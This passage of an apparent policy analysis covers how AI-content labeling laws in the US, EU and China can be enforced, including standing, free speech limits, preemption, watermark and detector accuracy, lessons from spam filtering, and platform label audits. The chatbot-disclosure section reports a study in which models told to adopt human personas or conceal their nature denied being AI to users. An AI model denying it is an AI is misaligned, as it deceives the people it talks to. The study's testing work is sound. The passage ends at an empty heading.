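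Plaintiffs do have a helpful precedent in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). The Court let voters sue for information about a group's political spending that the law entitled them to see, because it would have helped them judge candidates. A voter who watched an unlabeled fake of a candidate could make a similar argument. A viewer who wonders whether a shampoo advertisement used a synthetic actor would have a harder time making it.

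The retailers sued over emails in Washington have found that a standing defense may only send a case back to state court, where the federal limit on standing does not apply. A chatbot company sued under California's SB 243 can raise the same objection in state court, because the law gives the right to sue to a person who suffers "injury in fact", the phrase that federal judges use for standing. A California judge might read the phrase more generously than the Supreme Court does but cannot ignore it.

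Public enforcers, such as a county counsel suing under the AI Transparency Act in state court, do not have to find a viewer whom an unmarked picture misled. This matters more for labels than for most rules, because the harm from one unmarked picture may be tiny or impossible to trace to a particular person.

### Labels and free speech

The First Amendment is an obstacle for both officials and users because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Under *Zauderer* (1985), courts usually uphold a rule requiring a business to disclose facts about what it sells if the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a reasonable purpose and is not unduly burdensome. A required notice that a shop's assistant is a bot should pass easily, but courts review required labels on political speech much more strictly.

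*Kohls v. Bonta* tested a California law, enacted in September 2024, that restricted materially deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that year with an AI imitation of her voice. The law allowed parody only with a label, which in a video had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Candidates, election officials and anyone who received the content could sue over a violation. This was the broadest right to sue in any of California's AI laws, and it let a politician's supporters sue the politician's critics.

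Kohls sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024. A label of the required size would have filled the screen of Kohls's video, and the judge thought people could answer deceptive videos with more speech. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in place only the requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings, then struck the law down on First Amendment grounds in August 2025.

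The ruling concerned a label on political satire and does not rule out narrower requirements. Article 50 of the AI Act, for example, requires only a discreet disclosure in plainly satirical works. A machine-readable mark is legally safer still, since it does not interrupt a video or change how a joke comes across. California's legislators probably made the AI Transparency Act harder to challenge in court by giving up the visible label, whether or not they intended to. However, most viewers will never see the mark.

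A pending case may show how far states can go in requiring warnings in a commercial setting. The trade group NetChoice has asked a federal court to strike down a California law requiring mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state cannot make companies its "mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A victory for NetChoice would not necessarily invalidate AI labeling laws, because scientists dispute whether social media harms mental health, while whether software made a picture is a matter of fact. A ruling that companies need not carry any message they dislike would be a greater threat to those laws.

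### Could Washington override the states?

Congress preempted most state spam laws with CAN-SPAM, some only months after they passed. It has not preempted state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Since then the main attempts to override these laws have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts a law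 like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of these steps invalidates a state law. An executive order binds federal agencies, and an agency can override state law only with power Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no such power here. By late November, no court had ruled on the question.

Lawsuits can change a law before a judge decides anything. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any ruling, Colorado replaced it with a version built around notices. The center complained that the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado's legislators had amended the Act before. But the outcome suggests that disclosure duties remain when a state retreats from stricter rules,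 which would make enforcing them more important.

The most serious bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026; Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill's preemption clause covers new duties on AI developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. It exempts general consumer protection laws, rules for those who use AI, and protections for minors.

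Most of the laws in the table would survive under that wording. Attorneys general could continue their consumer protection suits, and Adam's Law would stand because it protects minors. The AI Transparency Act is the least certain to survive, because it regulates the companies that make generators. A hidden mark in a picture is not much like a report about risk, but a company facing penalties of $5,000 a day would have good reason to argue that it is one.

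Trahan's explanation of the bill in November went further in the states' favor, calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. CAN-SPAM did roughly the reverse for email. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. If Congress adopted floor preemption, companies would probably ask the courts to decide whether a fixed $5,000 a day protects people better than the federal penalty.

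## Can anyone prove that an AI label is missing?

A lawyer for a blind customer can show a judge a web page whose images have no descriptions, and noyb could do much the same with a cookie banner that had no reject button. A missing AI label is harder to prove because an unlabeled image is a violation only if AI generated or altered it, which is rarely clear from the image itself. Outsiders can still check chatbot notices, and they can often check whether a known company marks its output. For most other unlabeled content, they need evidence that only the provider or the publisher has.

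### Asking the chatbot

An investigator can easily record that a chatbot notice is missing, and a shop can check its own compliance just as easily. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that audited its chatbot notice under Article 50 and documented the result in about two hours. The feature's name, an icon and an opening message already told users they were dealing with an AI.

The investigator can also ask the chatbot whether it is human. A truthful answer does not replace the notice that users should have received at the start, but a false one makes it hard for the shop to argue that users could obviously tell they were talking to an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how six text models respond to this question. Each model was asked 20 versions of it under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 exchanges per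 model. When the instructions described an ordinary assistant, most models admitted to being AI almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When the instructions told the model to hide that it was AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so current rates may differ. But the same model gave very different answers depending on its instructions, so an investigator has to test the shop's own chatbot more than once. If a chatbot denies being AI half the time, five separate conversations have a 97% chance of producing at least one denial.

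Phone calls are harder to police because there is no page to inspect and, as Gausen and colleagues point out, the voice may be the only evidence. A company accused of using an undisclosed AI voice could say that an employee took the call. The investigator would then have to prove that the speaker was a machine, just as they would have to prove that an unlabeled image was made by AI.

### What an unlabeled image does not reveal

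Looking closely at a picture no longer helps much in telling whether AI made it. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, when guessing would be right about half the time.

Proving that AI made an image also does not prove that the image needed a label. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that the AI Act requires a visible label only if the image is a deepfake and the person who published it acted professionally. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), the exemption for personal use could cover a large share of the people who post AI content on social media.

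A violation requires all of these conditions, so uncertainty about each one compounds. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that AI made a picture, 80% sure that viewers would take it for a real photograph, and 50% sure that the account belongs to a business. If the three judgments are independent, the chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%.

### Evidence of where content came from

Signed metadata is the most precise evidence. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A generator that follows it attaches a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin, so software can confirm who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature shows that a particular company's system handled the file. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry such a record.

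A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. In text it is a slight bias in the choice of words, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, explain. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which possible next tokens are favored, and the generator leans toward those. In ordinary writing about half the tokens will happen to be favored ones. A detector that has the key counts them and reports a watermark if the share is too high to be chance:

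share > 1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of tokens and α the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With α at 1%, a text of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) must have more than 60.7% favored tokens, while one of 2,000 needs only 53.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that a watermark raises the average share to 62.5%. The detector would then recognize almost every marked text of 2,000 tokens but miss about three in ten of the 200-token ones. The bias is also weaker in predictable passages, where the model has few words to choose from.

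Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must watermark text once it reaches 200 tokens. The Code acknowledges that detection is less reliable for short passages. Many product reviews, social media posts and text messages are shorter than 200 tokens.

Finding a watermark in an unlabeled text does not prove a violation, even when the detection is correct. Delbianco and colleagues note that a watermark does not show who submitted, edited or endorsed a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text may carry the mark of its chatbot, Claude, because someone used Claude to proofread or translate it. The watermark can therefore flag a proofread text that the EU AI Act exempts, as Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, while a publisher may lawfully leave a fully AI-written article unlabeled.

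Providers can also keep their own records, such as fingerprints of the images they generate. A fingerprint is a short identifier that software computes from an image's content and stores in a database, so that later copies can be matched against it. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. A provider's logs may also show which account requested a picture, and when. That would help with the problem that defeated many spam cases, because it points to a person as well as a machine. But an investigator has to know which company to ask and needs either its cooperation or the legal power to compel it, and the company may never have kept the records.

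None of these methods works on every image, because marks can be lost or removed and some generators never add them. A missing mark is therefore not evidence that a person made the content.

Statistical detectors do not need a mark. They look for traits that are more common in machine output than in human work, which makes them the main option for content from a free model that someone runs at home. Delbianco and colleagues cite a mathematical limit on their accuracy. Take one AI-written text and one human-written text at random, and let A be the chance that a detector rates the AI text as the more likely to be AI. Then

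A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

where d measures how far the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If d is 0.5, the best possible detector ranks the pair correctly 87.5% of the time. If better models bring d down to 0.2, the limit is 68%, and at 0 the detector is tossing a coin. Such detectors also make far more mistakes about people who write English as a second language, so a regulator that relied on them would accuse those writers more often. For video, EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, tried a demonstration version of Nvidia's general detector and got mixed results.

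### Three wrong accusations in ten

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose a regulator scans 10,000 items, of which 500 are AI-generated, using a detector that catches 90% of the AI items and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The detector would correctly flag 450 items and wrongly flag 190.

| | AI-generated | Not AI-generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 190 | 640 |
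| Not flagged | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 640 flags, 190 (30%) are wrong, because the detector's error rate, though only 2%, applies to the 9,500 items that are not AI-generated. If only 100 of the 10,000 items were AI-generated, the detector would flag 90 of them and 198 others, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

Catching more AI content would barely reduce the share of wrong flags, which would still be 28% if the detector found all 500 AI items. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 10 wrong flags among 460. A second detector could help about as much if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since it would clear all but about four of the 190 wrong flags. But two detectors that look for the same traits will tend to misjudge the same photographs.

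The exceptions in the law further reduce the share of flags that identify violations. If half of the 450 correctly flagged items are exempt, because they are obviously fictional or come from private individuals, only 225 of the 640 flags, or 35%, identify a violation. That share is too low for an automatic fine but high enough to justify a letter. The regulator can ask a newspaper where a picture came from, and the newspaper should be able to name the photographer.

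### How many generators mark their output?

An investigator who generates an image does not have to prove that AI made it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, did this with 50 widely used image generators, well before marking became compulsory. They found these through Google and App Store searches and among the most popular systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They asked each generator for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and the two invisible watermarks that had public detectors, and read each provider's documentation.

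| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model and product | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Product that uses another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open model hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Product that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Both totals overstate how well the industry labels its images. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and 12 relied at least partly on metadata, which Rijsbosch and colleagues considered easy to remove. Five of the nine systems with a visible label let users avoid it, in some cases by paying, so only four, or 8% of all the systems studied, always applied one. However, the researchers could have missed watermarks that providers had neither disclosed nor made detectable.

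Nearly all the companies that built their own models marked their images, but the marks often disappeared when smaller firms built products on the same models. Only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face came from a provider listed in an EU country. A regulator can test a generator from anywhere, but fining a small app company in Turkey or Pakistan may be as hard as collecting from a foreign spammer.

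The most recent audit looked at detectors instead of marks. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported the results in August 2026, shortly after the California and EU rules took effect. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every image from its own generator. The timing makes this slightly weaker evidence of noncompliance, because the EU gave providers of existing systems until December 2 to mark their output. California's law had no such delay at the time, and Indicator chose companies large enough to fall under it.

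EBU found that the public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each recognize only content from that company's own tools, even though OpenAI has adopted Google's watermarking technology. Someone with a suspicious image must try them one by one, and even if every result is negative, the image could still come from a generator that has no public detector. Delbianco and colleagues report that the Code of Practice requires signatories to make watermark detection work across companies by February 2, 2027. It also calls for detection results that users can download with a digital signature, which would be easier to use as evidence than a screenshot.

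In August, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI content while keeping the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Anyone checking an image without the visible watermark needs software that can detect the invisible one.

### Who holds the key?

Text is harder to check than images because most outsiders cannot use the detectors. The Code lets providers restrict access to text detectors while the results remain unreliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use the detectors. Anthropic offers a free public tool that reads the signed metadata in files, but its text watermark detector is open only to approved organizations. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some business customers that need to check their own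 output. Byrne (2026) reports in *AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools.

The restriction has a sensible purpose, since without it a teacher could paste in a short essay, get a weak positive result and accuse an innocent student. But it also affects who can enforce the law. A campaign group such as noyb could probably obtain access and attach the results to a complaint. Competitors and law firms looking for defendants are not on Anthropic's list, so it would be much harder to file lawsuits in bulk over AI-written text, as happened with inaccessible websites.

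Only a provider's own detector can settle whether its text is watermarked, but outsiders can look for evidence without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes such a test on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks the model thousands of times to finish a sentence with one of four words, then checks whether its preferences shift with the preceding text as a watermark would cause. Ten initial versions found nothing, although the same method had detected a watermark that the researcher had applied to another model. A redesigned test found a large shift, but the result was inconclusive under rules fixed in advance because the model had refused some prompts more often than others. Unwatermarked models can also show similar preferences. A failed test of this kind therefore does not prove that a provider has broken the law.

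*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) warns that marking could become a compliance ritual if only the companies that run the systems can evaluate the marks. Regulators can avoid this problem because the law requires providers to prove that their marks work. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), Article 50 works as product regulation, under which a provider must be able to show at an audit that its marks are machine-readable, persistent and robust. A regulator can demand test results and use of the detector without needing the secret key.

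It is harder to say when the marking is good enough. Article 50 requires it to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), written before the final Code, notes that the Act gives no operational definition of these terms. The Code partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to test their detectors on texts of different lengths and subjects, and after ordinary changes such as translation. A company that marks nothing is clearly in breach, but one whose detector misses 30% of short texts could reasonably argue that nobody can do much better.

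### Do labels make unlabeled fakes more convincing?

If enforcement reaches only the companies that are easy to check, some AI content will be labeled and the rest won't. This risks the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false items make the items without warnings more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that in earlier research the effect persisted even after experimenters explained their labeling policy to participants.

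AI labels seem to have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images. But participants also became more receptive to false claims shown with human-made images, and more skeptical of true claims shown with labeled images. They were using the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it only described how the image was made. An experiment can detect this only if it includes human-made images and true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) criticizes an earlier comparison of label designs for using only misleading AI images.

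Honest publishers can also lose readers' trust by labeling. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites experiments in which people rated identical text as less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in whoever disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. A publisher that expects this loss of trust and knows that nobody can prove a label is missing has a reason to leave the label off.

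Whether labels do more good than harm depends on how many fakes get one. Let c be the share of fakes with a label, L the drop in belief that a label causes, and U the rise in belief in each unlabeled fake. Labels reduce deception overall if

c × L > (1 − c) × U

Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 percentage points and that belief in unlabeled fakes rises by 3 points (both figures are invented). Labels then help overall if more than 3/13, or about 23%, of fakes carry one. The threshold would be higher if the most harmful fakes were the least likely to be labeled. They probably are, because people who set out to deceive have the strongest reason to avoid labels. The calculation also leaves out the true stories that readers come to doubt.

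### What outsiders can police

| Duty under Article 50 | What an outsider can establish | What takes a key, records or an admission |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a chatbot | Whether a notice appears, and how the bot answers when asked | Whether software or an employee was replying, especially by phone |
| Mark AI output | Whether images from a known product carry a mark that a public tool can read | Whether text carries a watermark, and how reliable the marking is |
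| Announce emotion recognition | Whether a shop has put up a notice | Whether its cameras analyze emotions at all |
| Label deepfakes | Whether a label is visible | Whether AI made the content, and who published it in what capacity |
| Label text on public matters | Whether a label is visible | Whether AI wrote the text, and whether an editor reviewed it |

Emotion recognition may be the hardest of the five to police. A customer can see that a shop has a camera and no notice, but a camera whose software sorts faces by mood looks the same as an ordinary security camera. Watermarks and detectors can't help, because the system produces nothing that the customer sees. Complaints will probably have to come from employees or rely on a supplier's advertising that names the shop as a client.

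For deepfakes and text, outside evidence is most useful for starting an inquiry. A detector's flag, a mark from a known generator or an implausible detail in a picture can persuade an authority to write to the publisher, which then has to explain where the material came from. Private plaintiffs usually cannot demand records before suing, so they would have to sue without knowing whether AI made the material.

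## Can email services and platforms enforce labels better than courts?

Email providers have done more to stop spam than the courts have, because a provider can reject a message without finding out who sent it. In 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began rejecting bulk email from senders who did not prove their identity. Social media platforms could enforce AI labels in a similar way, and China already requires them to. Large American platforms have promised to label AI images and videos, but audits have found that they often fail to, even when the content comes from the best-known generators.

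### What filters did while lawsuits stayed rare

In the two years when all enforcers together filed about 50 CAN-SPAM cases, email providers blocked most of the spam sent to their customers. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses online and found that one free email service blocked 86% of the resulting spam and another blocked 95%. America Online reported that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003.

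Some providers told the FTC that they refused more than 80% of incoming traffic at the first connection, because it came from computers known for sending spam. They then used filters to score the remaining messages on their content and technical headers, and sent those that scored badly to a junk folder or discarded them. Providers also limited how much mail each customer could send. One provider found that spam from hijacked home computers on its network fell almost to zero after it set such limits and stopped those computers from bypassing its mail servers.

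Filters changed what people saw more than what spammers sent. The filtering company MX Logic still classed 67% of the email it handled as spam in the first eight months of 2005. Yet the share of people who told Pew that spam annoyed them fell from 77% to 67% in a year.

Businesses spent nearly $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004. Filters also stopped some mail that people wanted, and no court had to approve the blocking. Lyris, a marketing software company, estimated that American providers filtered out 3.3% of legitimate messages in early 2005 and 1.4% a few months later.

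### Checking who sent a message

A filter has to guess, and forged addresses make guessing harder. Sender authentication exposes many of these forgeries with three checks:

- SPF: the owner of a domain, such as a shop's web address, publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. The receiving service checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM: the sender's system adds a digital signature, which shows which domain signed the message and whether anyone has altered it since.
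- DMARC: the domain's owner publishes instructions for handling messages that fail. This check also requires the address that readers see to match the domain that passed the other checks.

A fraudster can still register a new domain and send deceptive messages that pass all three checks. But authentication makes it harder to impersonate a bank, and complaints build up against a domain that the sender controls.

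Few domain owners adopted DMARC, the strictest check, while it was voluntary. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined a million popular domains in 2017 and found that, among those set up to receive mail, 53.8% had an SPF record and 5.4% had a DMARC record. Email administrators interviewed for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) saw the value of the checks but had good reason to hesitate, because legitimate mail can fail them. If a student forwards university mail to Gmail, the message arrives from the university's computer instead of the original sender's, so it fails SPF. Mailing lists often alter messages, which breaks the DKIM signature.

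### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Google already required some form of authentication for every message sent to Gmail users, which cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In October 2023, Google announced stricter rules for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024. According to Webex, a communications company, Yahoo had matching rules, and both services planned to begin rejecting a percentage of noncompliant bulk mail by April.

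Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who does so once keeps that status permanently. Bulk senders must use all three checks and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. They must act on unsubscribe requests within 48 hours, whereas CAN-SPAM allows ten business days.

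Senders must also keep the rate at which users report their mail as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. For a company that mails 5,000 people, that means fewer than 15 complaints, and preferably fewer than five. A recipient who cannot sue under CAN-SPAM can therefore still hurt a sender by reporting its mail as spam.

Gmail's penalties depend on the violation. Gmail may reject unauthenticated messages or send them to the spam folder. It does not automatically block marketing email that lacks a one-click unsubscribe button, but the sender loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. Google also expects annoyed recipients to report such mail as spam, which hurts delivery of the sender's other email. In November 2025, Google tightened enforcement and began rejecting more messages, both temporarily and permanently.

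Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's results. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. Spam did not necessarily fall by 65%, since senders can also authenticate unwanted messages. Valimail sells authentication services and Google was judging its own rules, but software checks every message, so the results are easy to count. They show that a condition for delivery changed senders' behavior within a year, after a long period of slow voluntary adoption.

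### A blocked message compared with a fine

| | Blocked message | Fine under CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | Months or years |
| Certainty | Software checks nearly every message | About 50 cases of all kinds in two years |
| Cost of each case | Almost nothing | Investigators, lawyers and court time |
| Sender's identity | Not needed | Needed |
| Appeal | A request to Google, if the sender meets every rule | A court |

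A provider needs only the first two of the five steps between a violation and a penalty: noticing the violation and being reasonably sure of it.

A small penalty can deter more than a large one if it is much more likely to be imposed. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, whose expected fine was $500, earns $10,000 from each mailing and 40% of its customers use Gmail (both figures are invented). Each time Gmail rejects a mailing, the firm loses $4,000. It will fix its settings to avoid that loss, even if it doesn't know about CAN-SPAM.

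A fraudster loses much less, because blocking stops the rejected messages but leaves them their earlier profits and the freedom to try again from another domain. A court can freeze their assets or send them to prison. Google applies its rules to new domains on a faster timetable, which makes switching less useful, but some bad mail still gets through. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail blocks at least 99.9% of it, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, which could leave as many as 15 million a day undetected.

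Enforcement by email services is weakest on appeals. Gmail's rejection messages give the reason, such as a failed SPF check, so a company with a technical fault can often fix it without an appeal. A company that thinks the rule is unfair has nowhere to appeal. CAN-SPAM lets providers set their own policies on which mail to carry.

### China's duties for generators and platforms

Gmail can refuse unauthenticated mail because every legitimate sender can authenticate, but a social media platform cannot refuse unmarked pictures because most genuine photographs are unmarked too. The platform can label AI content it recognizes, but it has to ask uploaders or guess about the rest.

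China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025, make platforms do all of this. Companies that run AI generators must put a visible or audible label on many kinds of output, for example on a video's opening screen, and the label must stay on files that users download. They must also record in the file's metadata that AI made it, along with the company whose service produced it and a reference number. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months, which could lead investigators to the person who requested the file.

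Platforms that distribute content must check what users upload and attach one of three notices.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

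The platform also adds its own name and a reference number to the file's metadata so that investigators can trace the file. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and check their labeling materials. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously remove labels or sell tools for doing so.

The word "suspected" lets a platform act on evidence that would be too weak for a fine. If three in ten of a detector's flags are wrong, as in the earlier invented example, removing every flagged photo would punish many honest photographers. A cautious notice would still harm them, though less. The Measures forbid harming others through improper labeling but set out no procedure for a photographer who wants the notice removed. Officials punish platforms for labeling too little, so a platform in doubt has reason to label.

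In May 2026 the regulator made the declaration harder to skip by requiring uploaders to choose a category before a short video can appear, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The categories include AI-generated content, fictional or dramatized content, marketing and personal opinion. People who film real events may choose "no label required", which viewers do not see. An uploader who picks that option for an AI video can no longer claim to have forgotten the label, and the platform has a record of the false answer.

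### What Chinese officials report

Generators do most of the labeling. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reported that generators had labeled more than 150 billion items in the rules' first four months, while the leading social media platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. The gap is large partly because people never post most of what they generate.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has also published totals from several campaigns. They appear in TechNode (2026), Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), and two notices the regulator issued in July 2026.

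| Reported | Accounts penalized | Items removed | What the campaign covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Unlabeled AI content, including fabricated stories and impersonation | TechNode |
| July 6, 2026 | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Missing AI labels, unregistered models, poisoned training data and other faults | Regulator's notice on AI misuse |
| July 10, 2026 | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 | Missing or wrong labels on short videos, including staged scenes | Regulator's notice on short videos |
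| September 2026 | Over 49,000 | Over 5.6 million | False information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors | Xinhua |

Only the February figures come from a campaign aimed at unlabeled AI content, and even those include posts that would have been illegal with a label. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) called the campaign the first major enforcement action disclosed under the rules. China had 515 million users of generative AI by mid-2025, so the 13,421 accounts amount to about one for every 38,000 users. None of the totals comes with an estimate of how much unlabeled content remained, so they are a better measure of officials' activity than of compliance.

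According to the July 10 figures, platforms corrected or added labels 1.275 million times in about two months, roughly five times for each video they removed. So the usual consequence for users was a label they should have chosen themselves.

Officials have also acted against the companies that run the tools. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, had failed to label AI content effectively. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible. The regulator did not announce a fine.

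Xinhua's February report also describes a trade in removing labels. The cheapest tools cost 9.9 yuan, about $1.40, and customized services cost thousands of yuan. Sellers clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms, which differ in how well they detect AI. Chinese experts told the agency that the penalties for breaking the rules needed to be clearer. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University said the metadata cut the time needed to trace responsibility in one fake-news investigation from an average of 72 hours to 12. This is only one case, but it suggests that metadata can help investigators trace who is responsible, the step at which many spam investigations failed.

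### Platform duties in California and the EU

The EU's AI Act does not require platforms to label what their users upload. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to reduce serious risks such as election manipulation. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes, along with a simple way for users to flag them, as one possible measure. A platform that controls the risk in another way can comply without labeling everything. Violations can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the usual ceiling for Article 50 of the AI Act, but the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate, which a few missing labels would not prove.

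California's approach is more specific. AB 853, the 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act, requires large platforms to check files for origin data that follows a widely adopted standard, starting January 1, 2027. They must tell users when such data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, let users inspect the data, and not knowingly strip it out, as far as this is technically feasible. The duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and to search engines with more than two million monthly users. Legislators rewrote the Act in September 2026, so the duties that take effect may differ in detail from these 2025 terms.

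Unlike China's Measures, AB 853 does not make platforms ask uploaders about AI or search for traces of it. If someone strips the provenance data from a picture before uploading it, the platform can show the picture without a label and still comply. This avoids mislabeling real photographs by guessing, but the law's effectiveness depends on how often the data survives.

### Do platforms show the labels?

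Indicator, the publication that tested AI detectors in 2026, had already audited platform labels twice. Over three weeks in the fall of 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labeling 55%. TikTok labeled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

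In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Some of the failures began with the generators. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to add the group's signed metadata to images and videos made on its meta.ai site. Other failures arose during uploading, where the result depended on the device used. The system could work when the mark was present and the platform read it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. An Adobe executive who works on the C2PA standard told Indicator that many platforms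 read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

These were easy cases because the files came from well-known generators and Indicator was not trying to hide their origin, as a person spreading a fake would. The organization AI Forensics looked at content posted by users and found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results and 23% of that on Instagram. The Instagram figure is uncertain because only 13 of its top results contained AI imagery. Both Indicator audits took place before the EU and California rules took effect, so they measure how well the platforms kept voluntary promises.

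### Mistakes and private power

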